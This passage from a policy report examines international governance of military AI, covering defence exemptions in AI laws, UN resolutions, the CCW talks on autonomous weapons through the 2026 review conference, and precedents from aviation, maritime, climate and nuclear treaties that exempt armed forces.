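They found 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do.

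The survey excludes every instrument on defence and national security. Schwab and colleagues explain that civilian AI laws often exempt these fields, and that exemptions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample". They add that many rules on defence AI are unpublished, so a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. The survey therefore supports the claim that exemptions are common, but does not count them. It also does not cover the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

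The counts suggest that a defence exemption currently makes little difference to frontier AI in most of these jurisdictions. Where no law requires civilian companies to evaluate their models, exempting military developers relieves them of very little. The exemption would matter much more if these governments adopted binding duties like the EU's and also copied the EU's scope clause.

### The law that already binds armed forces

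Armed forces remain subject to international law when they use AI. The UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply at every stage of a military AI system's life, including its design and development. For example, an army that lets software choose its targets must still distinguish civilians from combatants.

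The existing duty closest to a safety test before deployment is in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state conducts this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

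An Article 36 review is a poor substitute for a red line on capabilities. Reviewers of a targeting system ask whether soldiers can use it lawfully, but they don't have to check whether the underlying model can copy itself or resist being switched off. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence reports may not count as a weapon or means of warfare, in which case no review would be required.

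### Declarations and summits

The newer texts written for military AI are all political commitments. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed that their armed forces should review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, train the people who use the systems, and test each system for a well-defined use. They also agreed on safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

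That last measure resembles the Global Call's proposed ban on systems that people cannot switch off. But the final declaration prohibits nothing, so it only recommends the safeguard, and it provides no way for other states to check for it. The February version also recommended that states keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the November text.

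The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. They met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026, and each summit produced a non-binding document. The United States and China both endorsed the Hague document. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul document. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the document, and the United States and China did not. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the next summit will take place in Nairobi in April 2027.

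### The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI

The Assembly's requests in resolution 79/239 were mild. It encouraged states to assess and discuss the implications of military AI, and called on them to help developing countries "on a voluntary basis". It gave a firm task only to the Secretary-General, who had to collect governments' views and write a report.

The resulting report, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, appeared in June 2025. The request for submissions drew 49, 31 of them from member states, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have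 more developed positions on those weapons than on military AI in general.

Many of the governments that replied wanted rules based on how armed forces use AI, not on the technology itself. Such rules could ban letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but they would not ban possessing a model with a dangerous capability. Guterres used the report to urge states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans will make any decision to use them. He also recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

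The Assembly then took the much smaller step of arranging a three-day informal exchange of views in resolution 80/58. It adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to support the exchange and then give the Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary.

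The exchange took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reported for the Arms Control Association that it was the first such gathering under UN auspices and that the United States stayed away. Joris and colleagues counted thirteen sessions, on subjects that included nuclear forces, cyber operations, and biological and chemical weapons; proposals for rules got only one hour. Participants generally wanted further exchanges but reached no consensus on what should follow.

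The UN has since added more opportunities to discuss military AI. dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reported that in October the director of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a forum where governments, companies and others would address responsible industry behaviour, a shared vocabulary and misuse by armed groups. A third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands followed in the autumn, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The United States told the disarmament committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", PressAfrik reported.

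### Where a military red line could be negotiated

Suppose a government proposed a ban on military models that can copy themselves across networks. The Global Dialogue's mandate would prevent it from taking up the proposal. The CCW talks cover autonomous weapons, and a self-copying model is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. The Geneva exchange could cover the subject but had no power to negotiate.

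The Security Council can discuss civilian and military AI together and make decisions that bind states, though the United States and China can each veto them. Britain, the United States and South Korea each convened a formal meeting there on AI and security between 2023 and 2025. South Korea's meeting, in September 2025, was not intended to produce a decision. When the subject returned a year later, the American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

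The General Assembly could still open treaty negotiations on military AI by a majority vote. So far it has neither done so nor recommended any general prohibition.

### One track or two?

The best practical argument for keeping military and civilian AI apart is that it lets governments agree on civilian AI. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 without a vote, while major military powers opposed its modest resolutions on military AI. Governments might never have created a scientific panel with a mandate to examine weapons programmes.

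But excluding military uses does not guarantee agreement. In November 2026 Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors, proposed a resolution on AI governance that expressly excluded them. The Assembly's economic committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57. CNews reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47. The United States and the EU objected. The Russian delegation said Western countries resisted because of the passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. On that account, the dispute was about commercial and political power, which no military exemption could have settled.

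Separate talks also allow negotiators to specialise. International humanitarian law permits attacks on combatants, and rules written to protect consumers or job applicants offer little guidance on such attacks. Bruun and colleagues interpret the choice of Geneva for the 2026 exchange as a wish to draw on the expertise built up there over a decade of talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats posted in the city can also keep the two sets of military talks from duplicating each other.

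Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, argue that this specialisation has drawbacks. Armies often build on the same general-purpose models as civilian customers and buy them from the same companies. However, the official sessions in Geneva focused on states and humanitarian law, with little discussion of the companies that train the models. Delegates also tended to treat military datasets as neutral inputs, even though some come from mass surveillance and need a legal basis under human rights law.

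Governments do not always keep military and civilian AI apart. Bruun and colleagues point out that the European Commission's 2025 strategy for spreading the use of AI includes defence among its 11 flagship sectors, a departure from the EU's usual separation of the two. The EU now promotes both military and civilian AI but regulates only civilian AI. This weakens the claim that military AI is too different to discuss alongside civilian AI.

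The case for separate military rules is good for battlefield decisions, which a specialised body of law already covers. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, which a model can acquire before it has a customer. Joris and colleagues propose applying the principles states have already accepted for civilian AI, such as transparency and oversight, and adding special military rules where needed. This would answer the objection that civilian rules do not fit war, but it would not persuade the governments that voted against a three-day exchange of views.

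## Did defence establishments block rules on autonomous weapons?

There is still no treaty on military AI, and a common explanation is that defence establishments (armed forces and the ministries that run them) block one. The best test of this explanation is the long dispute over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The subject is almost wholly military, so a treaty that exempted armed forces would have almost nothing to regulate.

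The explanation holds only if the opposition comes from states with a military stake in these weapons and defence establishments decide those states' positions. Votes and public statements provide good evidence on the first condition, but there is little evidence on the second.

### The talks since 2014 and the General Assembly votes

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through protocols that states join separately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus requirement to block proposals for binding law. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, so its claim needs checking against those states' statements and votes.

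At the previous review conference, in December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the same four states were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, and that an American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The parties gave a group of governmental experts ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (final report, quoted in Arms Control Association, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). In 2023 they gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025), and asked it to report to the next review conference in 2026.

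The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show positions that a consensus forum can hide. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted the votes in favour in the Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, for 2023 (*2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023) and 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2024 figures, from Human Rights Watch, are for the full Assembly. Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* reports that nine states, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, abstained in the committee vote of 29 October 2026.

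| Vote | For | Against | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

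Only Russia and Belarus opposed all four resolutions. India voted against the first but none since. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but opposed those of 2025 and 2026. The new administration in Washington is a better explanation for this change than the wording of the resolutions. The texts had become more demanding by then, which may explain part of the change, but the 2025 resolution only asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

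### The review conference of November 2026

States came to the Seventh Review Conference with more common ground than in 2021. The expert group had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for a preparatory meeting a few days later. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures on risk and accountability. His speech and the national statements from the preparatory meeting are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript.

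According to Human Rights Watch (2026), states reached the agreement by weakening widely supported provisions, as Russia, the United States and others had insisted. The final report omits the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and any requirement that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all of international law. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

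Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Supporters envisaged three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, Fakti.bg reported. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had suggested five years, Exame reported in *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

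On the opening day, 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that the parties could not adopt an agenda and that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the dispute into closed consultations. Russia then demanded many changes to the wording of the final document. Exame reported that an unnamed diplomat said on the last scheduled day that only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. The diplomat did not name the country, but participants told Exame that Russia was the main obstacle.

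However, some states that were willing to negotiate did not want binding law. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had sought a text everyone could accept.

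France was more flexible than its place on that list suggests. It had told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument. It did not say that the instrument had to be legally binding, which may explain how both accounts can be true.

The parties reached agreement before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. A News reported that the group is to recommend a legal form in 2028. A binding protocol remains an option. Thöni said the parties would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

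The mandate goes further than the one in 2021 because the experts must now write an instrument, where previously they had only to consider measures. But it does not commit any state to a ban or to binding law, and it does not restrict the development or use of autonomous weapons in the meantime. It also doesn't guarantee a finished text, because one state can still withhold consensus in 2028. Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still expected intensive negotiations.

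### The military arguments and the replies

At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The United States was less categorical and wanted more work on how the existing rules apply and on when an army should repeat its legal review of a modified weapon. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the United States said in 2021 that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires.

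The American list of open questions answers the Russian argument fairly well. Humanitarian law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but it does not specify how much a commander must know about what a machine will do after launch. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Austria warned that without clearer law, states would apply a "myriad of national approaches". These are good reasons to clarify the law, but a non-binding text could do that too. Supporters of a treaty must also argue that armies would set guidance aside when following it put them at a disadvantage.

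Several of the opponents also claim a humanitarian advantage. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of force, and Israel made similar claims in earlier sessions. The United States gave examples in a 2018 working paper on humanitarian benefits, including munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby, and automated identification of targets.

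Some of those benefits are plausible, but most don't require a machine to choose which people to attack. A soldier can use software that warns of civilians and still make the decision. A treaty that banned some systems and regulated others could still allow these uses. The stronger claim that machines choose targets better than soldiers is difficult to test, because outsiders often can't tell how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Governments that rely on this claim could publish more of their evidence for it.

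A more technical objection is that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would include existing air defences. The Phalanx gun on many American warships, for example, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile in automatic mode, because a sailor might not react in time. No navy would agree to remove it. The usual reply is to ban only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants to ban those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that fires at missiles would normally be restricted, not banned.

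The distinction is imperfect. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three crew members, which shows why defensive systems need limits too. But the argument that states cannot define the category has weakened. The United States itself praised the September report for describing these weapons clearly without including too much or too little.

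China has used definitions differently. In a 2018 working paper, it described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that operate without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn, expanding their functions beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict an army. Human Rights Watch's 2021 list of countries in favour of new law included China "on use only", which would leave China free to develop the weapons. In 2026 China joined the September consensus, abstained in October, and was reportedly open to a protocol in November. A researcher at the French Institute of International Relations described this as "carefully cultivated ambiguity", The Straits Times reported.

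Another objection is that adversaries would cheat. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had created, advised against a global ban partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. It also saw no reliable way to check compliance. Checking is hard because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. But a state could cheat on a voluntary code just as easily, so the risk of cheating does not explain why a government would prefer a code to a treaty. A better explanation is that a government can abandon a code more quickly once it suspects that its rivals are cheating.

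Jamming may be the most practical argument against requiring remote control, though Russia, the United States and India did not raise it in their September statements. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and manufacturers have responded with software that guides a drone over the last stretch after the link fails. If the law required a human to approve every strike through a live connection, these drones would be useless when jamming was heaviest.

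A well-written rule need not require that. When the pilot has already chosen the target, the drone is carrying out a human decision, so it arguably falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which do not depend on radio. The argument is much stronger for a drone that loses contact before anyone has found a target and must search for one itself. Supporters of a treaty particularly want to regulate this case, so military need and humanitarian concern conflict directly here.

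India said that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, and that states live in "different security realities". It asked for enough time to continue deliberating and opposed parallel rules in other forums. The concern about research would also matter for red lines on frontier AI, because civilian laboratories do much of the relevant work. It is a less convincing objection to a protocol on weapons, which could regulate a finished system without restricting the civilian research behind it.

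### Who decides inside governments?

Diplomats usually speak for their countries in Geneva. The UN's transcripts name the country that spoke, but not the ministry that drafted the statement or any ministry that objected to it. Defence officials and military lawyers do join delegations, but their presence is weak evidence of who is in charge, because the expert group's mandate called for states to bring "legal, military and technological" expertise. Supporters of a treaty needed that expertise as much as opponents did.

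Britain's defence ministry published the government's policy on lethal autonomous weapons in June 2022, in an annex to its own paper on the responsible use of AI in defence. The ministry evidently had a large say in the policy, but this does not show that the Foreign Office wanted a different one.

Germany's record offers some evidence that its defence establishment resisted binding rules, but it is ambiguous. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to work for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control. Five years later, when Germany had a different government, The Guardian counted it among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Military advice could explain this caution, but so could a diplomatic judgement that a treaty without the leading military powers would achieve little. Germany's public statements do not show which mattered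 more.

Some military officers have favoured limits. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He was defending a national policy of human control, not endorsing a treaty. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the Pentagon group that drafted its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, has argued that a ban limited to weapons that target people would be more feasible than a complete ban. Commanders have professional reasons to want limits, since they answer for what their weapons do and cannot plan around a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

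Some states with powerful armies have supported new law on autonomous weapons. Pakistan, where the army has great political influence and controls nuclear weapons, was among the 40 countries that Human Rights Watch listed as supporters in 2021. Its position may well reflect military interest, because it would gain from limits on India, its larger and richer rival. If so, a defence establishment can favour a treaty when it expects to fall behind a rival in developing the weapons.

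Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one, according to LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. Ukraine depends heavily on drones and has good reason to give them more autonomy, so it is the strongest counterexample to the claim that war makes such limits unacceptable. "Prepared to accept" may mean little more than not objecting, and Ukraine was not one of the seven sponsors, but its position was still more favourable than that of the United States. Russia, which is fighting the same war, led the opposition.

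The American votes are the best evidence against a purely military explanation. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one, although the Pentagon had much the same interest in autonomous weapons in both years. The new administration may have given more weight to military advice, or it may have disliked UN rules on AI for other reasons. In either case, the political leadership decided how much military interests would count.

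### Consensus, rivalry and industry

The consensus rule is the most popular rival explanation among campaigners. Laura Varella of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will wrote of "minority rule" after an expert session in 2024 (Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*). The consensus rule explains how a few states could stop the rest, but not why they wanted to.

The 163 states that voted for negotiations in October could start them in the General Assembly, where Russia and the United States have no veto. They have instead stayed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they keep losing, and in September many of them gave reasons for staying. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. South Korea wanted all the major states involved. Singapore said that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective"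 without the states most capable of building these weapons. The opponents therefore have informal leverage as well as a formal veto, because many supporters do not want a treaty without them. The states that banned landmines and cluster munitions went ahead without Russia and the United States.

A longer mandate can strengthen that leverage. When the CCW adopted its three-year mandate in 2023, Stop Killer Robots argued that the mandate was really meant to keep serious work out of the General Assembly. The new mandate could have the same effect until the end of 2028, because reluctant governments can say the experts should finish first.

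Great-power rivalry explains some of Russia's behaviour better than its views on autonomous weapons. In September Russia complained that observers had used CCW meetings for "accusatory, politicized statements" against states, according to another United Nations transcript. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. The dispute over observers also predates the 2026 proposal. In November 2024 Russia demanded restrictions on observers before it would confirm the rules of procedure, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). A year later the parties were struggling to find anyone willing to preside over the review conference, Reaching Critical Will reported.

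Rivalry also makes the fear of cheating more credible. ThePrint noted in March that In den Bosch's talks took place while several European states were leaving the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. But the United States and Russia voted together in 2025 and 2026, and we would expect them to take opposite sides if rivalry were the only factor. A shared interest in keeping their options open fits those votes better.

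The evidence for industry's influence is indirect. Stern attributed American and Russian resistance in 2021 to the size of the two countries' arms industries, and the other reluctant states in 2026, including Israel, South Korea, Turkey and France, also export weapons. However, a country with a large arms industry usually has a strong army too, so the votes would look much the same whether the resistance came from industry or from military interests. Distinguishing the two would require records of lobbying or of advice to ministers. The distinction hardly exists in Russia, where the state owns most of the large arms manufacturers.

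### What this predicts for other red lines

Military interests were behind the opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons, but it goes too far to say that defence establishments made the decision to block them. The governments that resisted binding law mostly build or buy these weapons, and many of their arguments concern military advantage. Defence ministries probably influenced most of their positions, but public evidence does not show them overruling presidents or foreign ministers. Russia did the most to obstruct the 2026 conference. Other states with strong armies, and even some at war, were open to a treaty.

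The American votes suggest that generals hold no fixed veto and that political leaders can change a country's position within two years. Lobbying those leaders may therefore be worthwhile for anyone proposing red lines that would reach military developers. During the conference, the United States told delegates that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, though it still hesitated over a binding treaty, Antena 3 reported. But a commitment that depends on particular leaders may end when they leave office, as American support for the General Assembly's resolutions did.

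Resistance will probably be strongest where a red line restricts development. In September Russia and the United States accepted a text on human judgement in the use of weapons, but they were among the states that insisted on changes that removed its references to design and development. A ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons concerns use, so it resembles the part they accepted. But a ban on training a self-copying model would restrict development itself, and governments that rejected even a mention of weapons development are unlikely to welcome such a ban unless they come to see the model as a danger to themselves.

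Governments may also accept a red line but ask to decide for themselves what it means. Russia, for example, endorsed human control over autonomous weapons but insisted that each state choose the form of that control. A frontier AI treaty with the same terms would allow superficial oversight, which participants in the Athens Roundtable expected governments to claim was enough.

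## What happened in other treaties that exempted armed forces?

Governments that resist binding rules on their armed forces have often accepted such rules for civilian use of the same technology. Treaties on aircraft, ships, greenhouse gases and nuclear material all exempt some military activity, and nearly every state has joined most of them. These treaties are the closest precedents for an AI red line that would bind only civilian developers.

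### What an exemption gains and what it gives up

An exemption makes a treaty easier for governments to join, because they can continue their military programmes, but it also reduces what each member gains, because its rivals can do the same.

This example uses invented numbers. Two rival states, A and B, consider banning a dangerous practice, and neither gains anything unless both join. Each state loses 2 points by giving up the practice in its civilian laboratories and 10 by giving it up in its military ones. In the first case, each state gains 5 points when its rival's civilian laboratories stop and 6 when its rival's military laboratories stop. In the second case, the military laboratories cause nearly all the danger, so the gains are 1 and 14.

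| Source of the danger | Net gain from a full ban | Net gain with a military exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of laboratory | 5 + 6 − 2 − 10 = −1 | 5 − 2 = +3 |
| Mainly military laboratories | 1 + 14 − 2 − 10 = +3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

If both kinds of laboratory are dangerous, the states join only if the treaty includes the exemption. But if the danger is mainly military, the exemption makes joining pointless, because each state would lose 2 points by joining and gain only 1 from the reduced danger.

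Rivals may also want different treaties. Suppose in the first case B's armed forces have little use for the practice, so B loses 4 points instead of 10 by giving up their use of it. B would gain 5 points from a full ban and only 3 from a ban with an exemption. But A still loses from a full ban and refuses it, so B accepts the ban with an exemption. Smaller states are probably often in B's position when they negotiate with a major military power.

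Political scientists and economists have studied a similar tension between how many states join a treaty and how much it requires of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They warn against reading too much into good compliance, because governments seldom negotiate treaties they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. A long list of members can mislead in the same way if an exemption has removed the obligations that states would find hard to meet.

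In a model by Downs and his co-authors, two states each start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of retaliating for two periods is enough to hold both to a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper treaties therefore need stronger enforcement, and leaving out the states that would most often want to cheat may be one way to get it. The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Climate negotiations have repeatedly proved him right, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Downs and his co-authors, however, wrote that they did not know whether states have to choose between breadth and depth.

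Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that states have to choose between wide membership and strict commitments only when every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven states set a single pollution limit by majority vote, the result is the limit preferred by the sixth strictest state. If only the five strictest join, the result is the tighter limit preferred by the third strictest. But if a treaty can set a different limit for each state, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken anyone else's commitment.

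A red line sets the permitted amount at zero for every state. Negotiators cannot offer a reluctant power a looser limit, so they have to narrow what the line prohibits, for example by exempting military uses. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, a statistical study of more than 200 global environmental treaties, found that specific obligations reduced membership but that monitoring and enforcement did not. This gives some reason to think that inspections would not deter states from joining, although few environmental treaties require states to let inspectors near military secrets.

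### Aircraft and warships

The table lists the main exemptions. Its last column covers only the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

| Treaty | What the exemption covers | Parties | Permanent members outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944), Article 3 | Aircraft in military, customs and police services | 193 | None |
| MARPOL, on pollution from ships (1973), Article 3 | Warships and other ships on non-commercial government service | About 160 | None |
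| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), Article 236 | The same ships, and state aircraft, but only from the environmental rules | About 170 | United States |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997), through a conference decision | Fuel for international flights and voyages, and multilateral operations under the UN Charter | 192 | United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), through paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement | Nuclear material in permitted military uses | About 190 | None |

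The Chicago Convention provides common rules on matters such as airworthiness and pilots' licences. The convention exempts military aircraft, but each party promises to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when it writes rules for its military aircraft. Each government decides what due regard requires. In 2014 Sweden and Denmark complained that a Russian military plane had flown close to an airliner's path with its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to controllers and other planes, turned off. Russia denied there had been any danger.

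The exemption has not stopped the convention from working, because states have little reason to cheat on it. Airlines want to land in foreign countries, so a government that ignored the common rules would hurt its own, whatever its air force did. A ban on a dangerous AI capability would be harder to maintain, since a state that secretly broke it might gain a lot.

Under MARPOL, each party must still ensure that its warships act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable", through measures that do not impair their operations. The environmental part of the Law of the Sea convention has almost the same wording. In practice a navy judges for itself what is practicable on its ships.

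Port inspections greatly improved merchant ships' compliance with oil pollution rules. Downs and colleagues recount that from 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged oil at sea at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can check in port, and allowed port authorities to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Detention is the most effective part of the system, but foreign port authorities cannot use it against navies because warships have legal immunity.

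The naval exemption probably does the sea fairly little harm, because merchant ships far outnumber warships and oil tankers were the main concern. It also did not bring the United States into the Law of the Sea convention, because Washington objected mainly to the rules on deep seabed mining, which the exemption did not affect.

### Military emissions

The climate exemption does more harm. Under a 1997 Kyoto decision, states do not count fuel for international flights and voyages, civilian or military, in their national totals. They also report emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter separately. Stuart Eizenstat, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 1998 that his team had worked with the Defense Department to protect the country's military position.

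The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that spared developing countries from binding limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The military exemption therefore removed an objection that was not decisive, and it left the other parties with a gap in the emissions accounts. The Council of Europe's AI convention may be in a similar position, since it excludes defence and still has few ratifications.

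The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces. Each state chooses its own target, and national totals still exclude emissions from multilateral operations. The United States joined the agreement but has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. Governments may also merge military fuel figures with other categories to keep them confidential, which makes the data hard to use.

In *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that the total military carbon footprint is about 5.5 percent of global emissions, with a range of 3.3 to 7 percent. The estimate includes supply chains such as arms factories, but not the effects of fighting. It covers all military emissions, including those that countries already report. A factory's fuel, for example, may be counted under industry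 in a country's totals. Only a few countries had usable data, so the researchers had to extrapolate, and the same lack of data makes it hard to say how much the exemption leaves out.

Even at the top of that range, a climate treaty that exempted armed forces would cover most of the problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. The risks of frontier AI may not be proportional to the share of laboratories exempted if a single exempt laboratory could cause a catastrophe.

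### Submarine fuel and nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent for frontier AI, because a small amount of exempt material could defeat the treaty's purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that these states do not divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium enough for one bomb.

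The treaty prohibits nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023), the committee that negotiated the model safeguards agreement worked from a note by the IAEA's Director General. The note already included language on leaving these other uses out of safeguards, because the treaty allowed them. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official and one of the exemption's most persistent critics, calls it a loophole. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), he attributes it mainly to Italy and Germany, which had pressed during the treaty negotiations for safeguards to cover only peaceful activities.

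The model agreement is IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which diplomats usually cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 14, which appears as Article 14 in many national agreements, sets out how a state can use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose:

1. The state informs the IAEA. It must make clear that the use does not conflict with a promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives from the material while safeguards are off.
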